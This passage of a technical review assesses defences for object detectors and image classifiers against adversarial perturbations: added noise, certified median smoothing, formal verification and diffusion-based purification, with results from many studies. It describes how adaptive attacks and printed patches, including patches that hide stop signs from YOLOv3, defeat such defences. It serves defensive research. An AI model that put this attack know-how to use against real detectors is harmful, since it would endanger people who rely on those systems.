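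The closest test of preprocessing against a whole-image attack used distortions other than Gaussian noise. *NumbOD* (2024) introduces an attack that shifts the bounding boxes and makes objects look like background. With a budget of 8 grey levels, it reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO from 51.0% to 0.4% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 17.8% for FGSM, 8.9% for TOG, 4.0% for PGD and 3.4% for DAG. The paper then tested two defences, changing the brightness of the attacked images and adding simulated spatter. At the highest severity, average mAP under attack stayed below 25%, which the paper counts as a failure of the defence. But a score near 25% would be a considerable recovery from 0.4%, so this result is weak evidence of how well Gaussian noise would work.

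Denoising images before they reach YOLOv5 has not worked much better so far. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), an autoencoder raised mAP under a Perlin-noise attack from 16.4% to only 17.0%.

The linear model gives a rough idea of what the missing experiment might find. A detector decides on each object mainly from the pixels in and around it, so the attack and the noise compete over a small part of the image. An object of 30 by 30 pixels covers 2,700 values. With an attack budget of 8 and σ = 30, the attack outweighs the noise by a factor of

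8 × √2,700 / 30 ≈ 14

For an object of 10 by 10 pixels, the factor is only 4.6. Noise therefore has a better chance of disrupting attacks on small objects than on large ones, although an attacker can also perturb the surrounding pixels. However, small objects are often the hardest to detect once noise is added.

### Hidden objects and false boxes

Noise usually lowers confidence scores. This suggests that it helps against fabrication attacks, by pushing false boxes below the threshold, but makes objects harder to recover after vanishing attacks.

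An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5 and noise lowers each raw score by 0.75 on average, as in the previous section's example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws. Suppose also that the noise doesn't disrupt the attack in any other way.

| Box after the attack | Score before noise | Draws in which noise corrects the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
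| Real object, barely hidden | 0.48 | 4% |
| Real object, well hidden | 0.05 | practically none |
| False box, barely above the threshold | 0.52 | 90% |
| False box, high confidence | 0.95 | practically none |

Lowering scores helps only against false boxes near the threshold. Chow and colleagues found that TOG produces false boxes with high confidence, so a small drop in scores would probably leave many of them in place. The drop also makes hidden objects harder to recover. Without it, noise would recover the barely hidden object in 42% of draws instead of 4%. Noise has to disrupt the perturbation itself to counter a strong attack, whether the attack adds false boxes or hides objects.

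The little evidence available fits the conjecture. For hidden objects, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser found that adding noise slightly lowered the detector's confidence in the people hidden by the patch. For false boxes, *SlowPerception* (2024) describes an attack on driverless cars. An attacker projects a pattern onto a surface in view of the car, causing YOLOv5 to report large numbers of objects that aren't there. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame then has to follow them all. In digital tests, the average processing time rose from 0.04 to 8.3 seconds.

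Strong Gaussian noise nearly stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to the defence, but it also sharply reduced mAP on clean images. The test favours noise because an attack meant to slow the system down fails whenever the detector returns few boxes, so even a detector that returned none would pass.

The two studies also differ in their detectors, attacks and noise levels, so the contrast between them could have other causes. A better test would be to run TOG's vanishing and fabrication attacks on the same detector with the same σ, and report precision and recall at a fixed confidence threshold as well as mAP.

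### When noise is worth its cost

Suppose that noise loses L detections per hundred objects on clean images and regains G per hundred on attacked ones. If a share p of all images is under attack and the images contain similar numbers of objects, the average change per hundred objects is

p·G − (1 − p)·L

This is positive only if

p > L / (L + G)

For example, if L is 5 and G is 20, the break-even share is 5/25, or 20%. Adding noise to every image then increases total detections only if more than one image in five is attacked. If the attacker adapts and G falls to 2, the break-even share rises to 71%. If G is zero or negative, adding noise to every image never increases total detections.

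The 2020 patch experiment doesn't report numbers of detections, but mean confidence can serve as a rough substitute.

| Defence | Images | L | G | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 32 training | 0.009 | −0.002 | never pays |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 3 test | 0.005 | −0.144 | never pays |
| 3 × 3 blur | 32 training | 0.000 | 0.628 | any attacks at all |
| 3 × 3 blur | 3 test | 0.009 | 0.640 | 1.4% |

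Noise does almost no harm here, but it has no benefit either. Blur is worth using even if attacks are rare, as long as the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

The same formula gives the lowest possible break-even share. Let R be the detector's recall on clean images without noise. In the best case for the defence, the attack hides every object and the noise undoes the attack completely, so recall on attacked images rises from zero to R − L. G is then R − L, and the break-even share is L/R, the fraction of clean detections that the noise loses.

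In the July 2026 study of people and statues, YOLOv10m's recall fell from 84.7% to 80.6% at σ = 30. Even in the best case, about one image in 21 (4.1/84.7) would therefore have to be under attack before the noise did more good than harm. The smallest YOLO12 model lost a quarter of its mAP on COCO at σ = 10 to 30. Although mAP doesn't count detections directly, this suggests that roughly a quarter of all images would have to be under attack before noise of that strength helped overall.

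These sums treat every missed object as equally serious, but an attacker will choose the moment when a missed object does the most harm. If a miss on an attacked image is k times as costly as one on a clean image, the condition becomes

p > L / (L + k·G)

With L = 5, G = 20 and k = 100, the break-even share drops from 20% to 0.25%. An operator worried about rare but disastrous attacks could reasonably accept some loss on ordinary images, provided that G is positive against those attacks. False boxes would need a similar calculation, based on the harm they cause.

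### Patch defences against adaptive attacks

The benefit of Gaussian noise depends on how much the attacker knows. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested 11 patch defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The benchmark includes defences based on smoothing and on randomness, but not plain added noise.

Without a defence, patches that hide people reduced AP for the "person" class to an average of 31% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. LGS, a defence that smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, raised it to 72%. LGS is a more selective version of the blur that worked in 2020. However, Zheng and colleagues found that an attacker can bypass it fairly easily by training a smoother patch. A smoother patch would probably defeat a 3-by-3 blur too.

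Two of the defences, DIFFender and NutNet, use generative models to find patches. DIFFender withstood adaptive attacks better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the random draws in DIFFender's diffusion model, which make it harder to train an adaptive attack.

That is weak support for adding Gaussian noise, because DIFFender and NutNet differ in much more than randomness. A diffusion model is hard to attack through gradients partly because of its complexity. PAD, another defence, also held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model and its reliance on the meaning of image regions. Before the attackers adapted, DIFFender was much less effective than NutNet, with an average AP of 56% against 77%. Random resizing also seemed to resist adaptive attacks on classifiers until Athalye and colleagues averaged over enough draws.

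Gaussian noise is easy for an attacker to differentiate through, unlike a diffusion model, because gradients pass unchanged through addition. Attackers already train printed patches over random positions, sizes and lighting so that the patches work on moving objects in front of a real camera, and they can include noise in that training with very little extra work.

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made patches that hide stop signs from YOLOv3, adding random noise and other changes during training. They argue that pixel-level preprocessing is therefore unlikely to disrupt the patches, but they did not test this. In road tests filmed by phone from a car at 30 kilometres an hour, the patches hid the sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads.

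## Guaranteed detection by taking the median over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but it works by counting votes for labels across noisy copies of an image. Votes are harder to count for a detector, which may return seven boxes for one noisy copy and six for the next, in a different order. Boxes around the same car will also rarely have identical coordinates, so almost every box would get a single vote.

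*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by turning the detector's output into a fixed-length list of numbers and taking the median of each number over many noisy copies of the image. This method was the first certified defence for object detectors. It needs no retraining and treats the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, as a black box.

### Why the median works better than the mean

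Suppose a detector puts the left edge of a box at pixel 100 in 60% of the noisy copies and at pixel 300 in the other 40%, where it has detected a neighbouring object instead. The median is 100, while the mean is 180, which fits neither object.

The mean also has a much weaker guarantee, because the bound on it depends on the full range of possible values. Chiang and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 (64 on the 0–255 scale) and an L2 budget of 0.36, both on the 0–1 scale. If the image is 416 pixels wide and the mean position of an edge is pixel 208, then even if all the noisy copies agree to within a pixel, the theorem for means guarantees only that the attacked mean lies between pixels 31 and 385.

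The bound on the median depends on how closely the copies agree. For an L2 budget ε, the attacked median lies between two percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the unattacked image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ) = Φ(−0.36/0.25) = Φ(−1.44) ≈ 7.5%

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ) = Φ(1.44) ≈ 92.5%

If the copies agree to within a pixel, no attack within the budget can move the median by more than a pixel.

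The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question and applies the classifier theorem. Let t be the 92.5th percentile of the left edge's position over the noisy copies. The question is whether the edge is at or below t, and the answer is yes for 92.5% of the copies. An attack of length 0.36 can lower that share to Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 50%, but no further. At least half of the attacked positions are therefore still at or below t, and so is their median. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

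### Turning boxes into a list of numbers

To process an image, the defence

1. makes 2,000 noisy copies, cleans each with a denoiser and runs the detector on it;
2. puts the boxes from each copy into bins, according to their class and which cell of a 3-by-3 grid contains their centre;
3. sorts the boxes in each bin by position, gives each one a numbered slot, and fills the unused slots with infinity;
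4. takes the median of each coordinate and label in each slot over all the copies.

If the median in a slot is infinite, the defence returns no box there. An object that the detector misses in more than half of the copies therefore usually disappears from the output.

Binning and sorting matter because one unreliable detection can spoil the certificates for neighbouring detections. Suppose three cars in one bin have left edges at pixels 50, 150 and 300. The detector finds the second and third cars in every noisy copy, but the first in only 70% of them. When it misses the first car, the other two each move up one slot in the sorted order.

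| Slot | Left edge in 70% of copies | Left edge in 30% of copies | Median | 92.5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | infinity | 300 | infinity |

The medians are all correct, but the upper limits are so far off that none of the three cars gets a useful certificate. If the first car had been in its own bin, the other two would have kept useful certificates. Binning by class also avoids taking the median of class numbers, which have no meaningful order.

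Because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of the true percentiles, Chiang and colleagues used slightly more extreme ones, chosen so that each limit holds with 99.999% confidence. These are roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample, so an object must appear in about 95% of the copies to get a certificate. A finite limit at this confidence level requires at least 148 copies.

### The worst possible box

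The percentiles give each of the four sides of a box a lowest and a highest possible position, and combining these extremes gives 2⁴ = 16 boxes. The defence computes the IoU of each box with the one a person drew and keeps the lowest value. This is the worst case unless the limits are so wide that opposite sides could meet, in which case the IoU counts as zero. Chiang and colleagues call a detection certifiably correct if its lowest IoU is above 0.5 and its label can't change.

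Small objects have much less room for error. Suppose the median box fits the object exactly and each side could move by the same distance in either direction. The worst case is then that all four sides move inwards. A 100 by 100 pixel box passes the test if each side can move by up to 14 pixels, since 72² / 100² is 0.52. For a 20 by 20 pixel box, the limit is just under 3 pixels.

### Results on COCO

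Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images, using the denoiser that Salman and colleagues had trained for classifiers at this σ. Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under any attack within the budget. All figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Bins | Denoiser | AP, undefended | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | none | yes | 48.66% | 21.51% | 1.24% |
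| YOLOv3 | class and location | yes | 48.66% | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| YOLOv3 | class and location | no | 48.66% | 9.49% | 0.44% |
| Mask R-CNN | class and location | yes | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | class and location | yes | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

The denoiser makes the largest difference. Noise with σ = 64 is about twice as strong as the noise that made newer YOLO models lose between a few per cent and a quarter of their accuracy, and YOLOv3 wasn't trained on noisy images. Taking a median can't restore an object that the detector misses in most copies. Matching the boxes also matters, since the bins raised AP by half and more than tripled certified AP. Sorting by position worked better than sorting by score in most setups, presumably because noise changes the order of the scores more easily than the order of the positions.

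Even with the denoiser, smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP on clean images by about a third. By the break-even formula in the previous section, with AP as a rough substitute for recall, at least a third of all images would have to be attacked for smoothing to do more good than harm, even if it undid every attack completely. The loss may be slightly smaller than the table shows, because Chiang and colleagues computed the smoothed AP from only five confidence thresholds, in a way that tends to underestimate it.

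Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are more accurate than YOLOv3 on clean images without the defence but less accurate with it. Their certified AP is also less than half of YOLOv3's.

The precision and recall of the best YOLOv3 setup show where the certified AP of 4.2% comes from:

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
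| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

At the lower thresholds, the method guarantees that the detector will still find about one object in seven, which is poor but better than an AP of 4.2% might suggest. The AP is brought down by certified precision, whose denominator counts every box that an attack might add. A slot that is empty in most copies but filled in more than about 5% of them counts as a possible false box. Certified recall is therefore the more relevant measure for an operator who worries only about vanishing attacks.

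### How much the certificate understates the defence

To test how tight the certificate is, Chiang and colleagues adapted the DAG attack to their best smoothed detector. The attack took 20 PGD steps and averaged the gradient over five noisy copies at each step. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, whereas the certificates at a threshold of 0.8 allow recall to fall by almost half. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

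The guarantee is loose partly because the method works out the worst attack separately for each side of each box, then assumes that all these worst cases happen together. A real attacker has to use one perturbation for the whole image, and the perturbation that moves one car's left edge furthest is unlikely to be the worst one for every other box.

The attack is weaker evidence because twenty steps with five draws each is short by the standards of the work on classifiers, and a longer attack might do more damage. Chiang and colleagues also give no figure for the same attack on the undefended YOLOv3, so it is hard to say how much of the resistance comes from smoothing and how much from the attack being so short.

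### How small the budget is

At 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size for YOLOv3, a colour image has 519,168 values. An L2 budget of 0.36 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.13 of a grey level. The same budget could instead change about 8,400 values, or 1.6% of the total, by one full grey level. A TOG attack that changes every value by its full L∞ budget of 8 grey levels has an L2 norm of 22.6, about 63 times the 0.36 budget.

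Larger budgets quickly become harder to certify because the percentiles move towards the most extreme copies. Chiang and colleagues measured this on the first 500 COCO images with a confidence threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, precision was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%.

| L2 budget | Percentiles that limit the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 34th to 66th | 63.1% | 13.5% |
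| 0.25 | 16th to 84th | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th to 92.5th | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd to 97.7th | 15.8% | 6.8% |

More copies can't extend the budget very far. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion noisy copies to certify a radius of six times σ. At σ = 64, that radius would be 1.5, a fifteenth the size of the full 8-level attack.

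A budget this small can still harm an undefended detector. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, attacked SSD, a single-pass detector like YOLO, with an L2 budget of 1.0. On their 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images, that allows an average change of at most about 0.14 of a grey level per value. On pictures of airport runways, SSD's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 95.1% to 16.0% under TOG's vanishing attack, and to 1.6% under a PGD attack on the box coordinates. On street scenes, the vanishing attack reduced it from 79.8% to 32.7%. These attackers could change values in memory by fractions of a grey level, but saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away many changes that small.

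### Certified detection since 2020

Median smoothing remains far too slow for video. A detector that normally processes 30 images a second would need more than a minute for the 2,000 copies of one image. Faster certification methods exist for classifiers, but they don't carry over directly to detectors. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* speeds up certification nearly tenfold for classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its linear approximation is harder to justify for a detector because non-maximum suppression can make a box appear or vanish abruptly. Even a tenfold speed-up would leave the equivalent of 200 runs per image.

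Matching boxes better across copies could raise the certified figures without changing the detector. Chiang and colleagues suggested learning to match the boxes instead of sorting and binning them. Neither the 2025 survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* nor the review of certified detection by Lébé and colleagues describes a detector that does this. The survey lists only two certified defences for detectors, median smoothing and a verifier for images with a single object, and Lébé and colleagues say the field is still at an early stage.

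Formal verification doesn't use noise. It calculates the range of values that each layer of a network could produce for any permitted change to the image, and uses these ranges to set limits on the final boxes. The calculation grows quickly with network size. According to Liu and colleagues, existing tools for detectors handle two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three simpler ones, and even a basic version for YOLO with 640-by-640 images could need over 5,000 gigabytes of memory. The most relevant result for YOLO is a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar, which Lébé and colleagues describe. It is a modified YOLOv2 certified against L∞ perturbations, but only on crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

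Liu and colleagues made verification practical for full-sized, unmodified YOLO models by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their method

1. runs the detector on thousands of randomly perturbed copies and estimates a range for every number in its output;
2. uses an optimiser to search that range for any output from which non-maximum suppression would fail to return a correct box for the object;
3. checks whether the network could really produce the bad output, and narrows the range if not.

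The test takes 37,000 samples per object. If an object passes, at least 98% of random perturbations within the budget leave it detected, with 98% confidence. Liu and colleagues tested medium and large models from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 100 COCO images. For the largest YOLO11 model, their figures imply that about 71% of objects passed with an L∞ budget of one grey level and about 62% with a budget of two.

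Those percentages describe random perturbations, so they aren't comparable to a certified recall of 11 to 15%, which also covers perturbations computed by an attacker. In the linear model, a computed perturbation on a 640-by-640 image shifts the score about 1,100 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size, so a detector can still find an object after 98% of random changes and yet miss it under attack. Liu and colleagues' comparison with PGD supports this. Their limits on the IoU differed on average by 0.42 to 0.53 from the lowest IoU that PGD found, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is useful for measuring how a detector copes with sensor noise, but it doesn't defend the detector because it leaves it unchanged.

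Another approach is to build the detector so that small changes to the image can have only a limited effect. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD mostly from 1-Lipschitz layers, the kind used in some certified classifiers. On PASCAL VOC, under TOG's vanishing attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the rebuilt detector had an mAP of 37.4%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary SSD. However, the rebuild lowered clean mAP from 78.7% to 56.6%. On street scenes, a less constrained version had a clean mAP of 80.0%, slightly above ordinary SSD, and scored 76.3% under the vanishing attack with a budget of 1.0.

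The rebuilt detector takes about twice as long to train but runs as fast as the original, so it is much more practical than running a detector on 2,000 noisy copies. The budgets in these tests are also three to eight times the budget Chiang and colleagues certified. However, the results come from testing against attacks, so they carry no guarantee. Lébé and colleagues left the part of the network that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, and they present certification as future work.

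Certificates against adversarial patches use a different method. The 100-by-100-pixel patch in the previous section's estimate has an L2 norm of about 68 on the 0–1 scale, almost 200 times the perturbation limit in the median-smoothing experiments, so adding noise cannot realistically guarantee detection against it. *DetectorGuard* (2021) instead adds a certifiably robust image classifier to an ordinary detector to catch objects hidden by a patch. Mistakes by that classifier forced a heavy trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images.

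*ObjectSeeker* (2022) drops the classifier and masks parts of the image so that the detector can find the object in a version without the patch. Its guarantee covers patches that hide objects, but neither patches that create false boxes nor faint changes to the whole image.

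## Adding noise and then removing it with a denoiser

Noise strong enough to disrupt a perturbation also hides detail that the model uses. A denoiser can restore some of that detail before the model runs. In certified smoothing, the denoiser only has to make the noisy copies clear enough for the model to classify, and the vote provides the guarantee. The defences in this section restore one image and run the model on it once, without a vote or a certificate. They rely on the denoiser to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

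### Diffusion purification step by step

The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses an existing diffusion model, the type of image generator that Carlini and colleagues used for certificates, and an existing classifier. The diffusion process has a time t that runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The defender chooses a time t* in between, which sets the amount of noise. The method then

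1. rescales the pixel values to run from −1 to 1;
2. shrinks them slightly towards mid-grey and adds Gaussian noise n, all in one calculation;
3. runs the diffusion process backwards from t* to 0 in steps of h = 0.001;
4. gives the result to the classifier.

The second step is

x(t*) = √α · (x + δ) + √(1 − α) · n

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases, and each entry of n has a standard deviation of 1. Each backward step replaces the current image x with

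x + h·β(t)·(½x + s(x, t)) + √(h·β(t)) · z

Here β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and z is a small, newly drawn noise sample. The diffusion model computes s, which estimates the direction in which images become more probable at that noise level. Repeating the step therefore moves the image towards the images the model was trained on.

Relative to the unshrunk image, the noise has a σ of 127.5 × √((1 − α)/α) grey levels. With the usual noise schedule, Nie and colleagues' settings work out as follows:

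| Images | t* | σ | Backward steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attacks | 0.075 | 33 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks | 0.1 | 43 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 66 | 150 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.4 to 0.5 | 260 to 435 | 400 to 500 |

The weakest setting is close to the σ of 32 that Zhang and Liang used without a denoiser. Most of the others are too strong for a classifier that was not trained on noise.

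### Leftover perturbation and lost detail

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the forward process adds noise, and they conclude that the noise "washes out" the perturbation. But moving closer is not the same as becoming close. For one CIFAR-10 image and a perturbation of 8 grey levels per value, Zhang and Liang's formula gives a divergence of

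3,072 × 8² / (2 × 43²) ≈ 53

which is about 100 times the most their guarantee can tolerate. The noisy image still contains plenty of information about the perturbation. Whether the perturbation survives depends on how the denoiser treats it.

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the L2 distance between the clean image and the purified one. The bound is the length of δ plus two terms that grow with t*. It is smallest when t* is zero and the defence does nothing, so it reflects the damage that purification can do but not the benefit.

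In experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. On the face photographs, where the classifier identified whether a person was smiling, raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 increased accuracy under attack from 55.7% to 59.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6%. At the higher noise level, the generator redraws much of the face and can get the expression wrong.

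*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in the image. It found that the purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation and rarely restore the original image.

### The first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, using EOT with 20 draws to average out the defence's randomness. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure had 70.6% accuracy under attack and 89.0% on clean images. The best comparable network trained on attacked images had 65.2% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 40.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.9% for the best ResNet-50 trained on attacked images that they tested directly.

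Fixed attacks, with perturbations computed on the classifier alone, barely reduced accuracy when DiffPure was used. Nie and colleagues measured 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on ImageNet, about the same as on clean images. These results are far better than those for single-draw noise against strong attacks, and later work has not overturned this finding.

The results against adaptive attacks were less reliable, because the attacker has to compute a gradient through a hundred or more runs of a large network, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

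### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, in which the attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The whole calculation then fits in memory, so ordinary backpropagation works. The resulting gradient only approximates that of the real defence, but it proved much more useful than the adjoint method's. The table gives the accuracy of DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The first and fourth rows are Nie and colleagues' results, and the others are Lee and Kim's.

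| Attack | How the attacker handles the purifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | ignores it | 89.6% |
| BPDA | runs it, but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged | 81.5% |
| PGD | adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack | surrogate process | 63.6% |
| PGD | surrogate process | 46.8% |

The defence is much the same in every row, so the fall from 90% to 47% comes from the attacks. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) had been the usual test for purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes its weakness here to the substantial changes a diffusion model makes even to clean images. Blurring or JPEG compression leaves an image nearly unchanged, so BPDA's approximation is roughly correct for those defences.

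Lee and Kim's results also suggest that adding fresh noise during the backward process matters less than it first seemed to. Nie and colleagues had found that a backward process scored 39.9% without fresh noise and 70.6% with it. Under Lee and Kim's attack, a purifier scored 37.2% without fresh noise and 44.8% with it at t* = 0.1. At t* = 0.2, the scores were 51.3% without it and 50.4% with it. Most of the original gap probably arose because the version with fresh noise was harder to attack.

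The best noise level also differed between the two tests. In Nie and colleagues' test, accuracy under L∞ attack peaked at t* = 0.075, where σ is about 33. In Lee and Kim's test, which used only five backward steps, accuracy kept rising until about t* = 0.2, where σ is about 92. A weak attack can therefore lead a defender to choose too little noise.

One variant, GDMP, steers the backward process so that the restored image stays close to the input image. This preserves detail but can also preserve the perturbation, which is part of the input. Lee and Kim measured 87.7% clean accuracy and 38.4% accuracy under attack without steering. Steering by a structural similarity score raised clean accuracy to 93.8% but lowered accuracy under attack to 6.9%.

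Purification can even make a robust classifier less robust. A network trained on attacked images scored 69.0% under attack without a purifier, 58.2% with one at t* = 0.1 and 53.0% at t* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had reported that adding a purifier to such a network helped, but they used the weaker attack.

Lee and Kim improved the defence by purifying each image eight times, adding little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combining ten such runs. This raised accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10, still about ten points below the best network trained on attacked images. On ImageNet, the defence kept 42.2% accuracy under attack, three points above the best such network in their comparison, although the attack there took only 20 steps.

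### How low the true figure is

Later estimates are mostly lower still. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, to 45.8%, compared with 71.3% in the original test and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews these re-evaluations and describes the early robustness estimates as too high.

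*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 PGD steps, or nine of 64 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs, and an earlier attempt with a different method had used about 2,000 GPU-hours. The paper also notes that the purifier's randomness sometimes causes errors on images that the classifier otherwise gets right, so a worst-case count over many steps includes some chance errors as well as successful attacks.

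Re-testing can also raise the estimates. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saved that attack's final images and ran them through the defence again with fresh noise, and accuracy was substantially higher than first reported. As with single-draw noise, the appropriate accuracy figure depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many.

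The most damaging attack, DiffBreak (2025), makes broad, smooth changes instead of staying within a small L∞ budget. The image still looks similar to a human viewer, and the changes resemble the normal variation in photographs, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. In a test on only 64 CIFAR-10 images, *TARO* (2026) found that DiffBreak reduced both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% accuracy. TARO's own purifier, which optimises the restored image, did substantially better. These results aren't comparable with those for a budget of 8 grey levels.

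Even so, purification has worked much better than noise alone. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under PGD. By Lee and Kim's figures, DiffPure lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.4 points and raises it on attacked images by 46.8 points, so it improves average accuracy if more than about one image in eight is under adaptive attack.

### Putting the noise where the perturbation is

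Recent purifiers are designed to apply noise more selectively. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) base *MANI-Pure* on the observation that common attacks mostly change fine detail (high frequencies), while the broad shapes that identify an object are in the low frequencies. Adding equal noise everywhere damages both the fine detail and the broad shapes.

The method splits the image's frequencies into eight bands and measures the average strength M of each. It weights each band by roughly 1/M^γ, with γ between 1.6 and 1.8, so weak bands get the most weight. It then converts the weights into a map that sets how much noise each pixel receives. During the backward process, a second component, FreqPure, keeps the strength of the low frequencies from the incoming image and takes the high frequencies from the generated one.

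| Classifier and images | Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | DiffPure | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | MANI-Pure | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet, ε = 4 | DiffPure | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet, ε = 4 | MANI-Pure | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | MANI-Pure | 92.6% | 61.3% |

The gain in clean accuracy is convincing because it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. The figures under attack need more caution, since Huang and colleagues used ten PGD steps with ten draws each, while Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 draws. Huang and colleagues report that more steps made little difference. But on CIFAR-10, their attack lowered CLIP's accuracy by only one point when plain DiffPure defended it, and longer attacks have halved the accuracy of another classifier with the same defence.

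With WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure leads Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier by 5.5 points. Huang and colleagues report the same figure for that purifier as Lee and Kim did, so it probably comes from the longer attack, and some of the lead may be due to MANI-Pure facing an easier test.

A purifier that deliberately preserves the low frequencies of the incoming image also seems a natural target for an attack like DiffBreak, and Huang and colleagues did not test their purifier against one.

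### Autoencoders and filters in front of YOLO

Denoisers have been tested much less with object detectors than with classifiers. The December 2025 study *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* put a very small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5 and tested it on 999 COCO vehicle images under a Perlin-noise attack.

| Images | mAP, IoU 0.5–0.95 | mAP, IoU 0.5 | mAP, IoU 0.75 |
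| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| Attacked | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| Attacked, then denoised | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder recovered 14% of the loss at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 5% averaged over stricter thresholds. At 0.75, it slightly increased the loss. The study attributes this to fine detail lost when the autoencoder compresses the image to half its width and height.

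This is a weak test of denoising in general. The network has a single layer of compression and was trained only to reproduce clean images, so it never learned to remove noise or perturbations. The attack used a ready-made texture instead of YOLOv5's gradients and did not account for the autoencoder. The study does not report mAP for clean images passed through the autoencoder, so its effect on accuracy without an attack is unknown.

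A bilateral filter combined with a three-layer denoising autoencoder did better on YOLOv4. The bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which keeps edges sharp. Under a PGD attack that makes boxes vanish, the defended detector found 88% as many correct boxes as on clean images from PASCAL VOC, and 86% as many on COCO. These figures are based on box counts, so they can't be compared directly with mAP.

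### Diffusion models against patches

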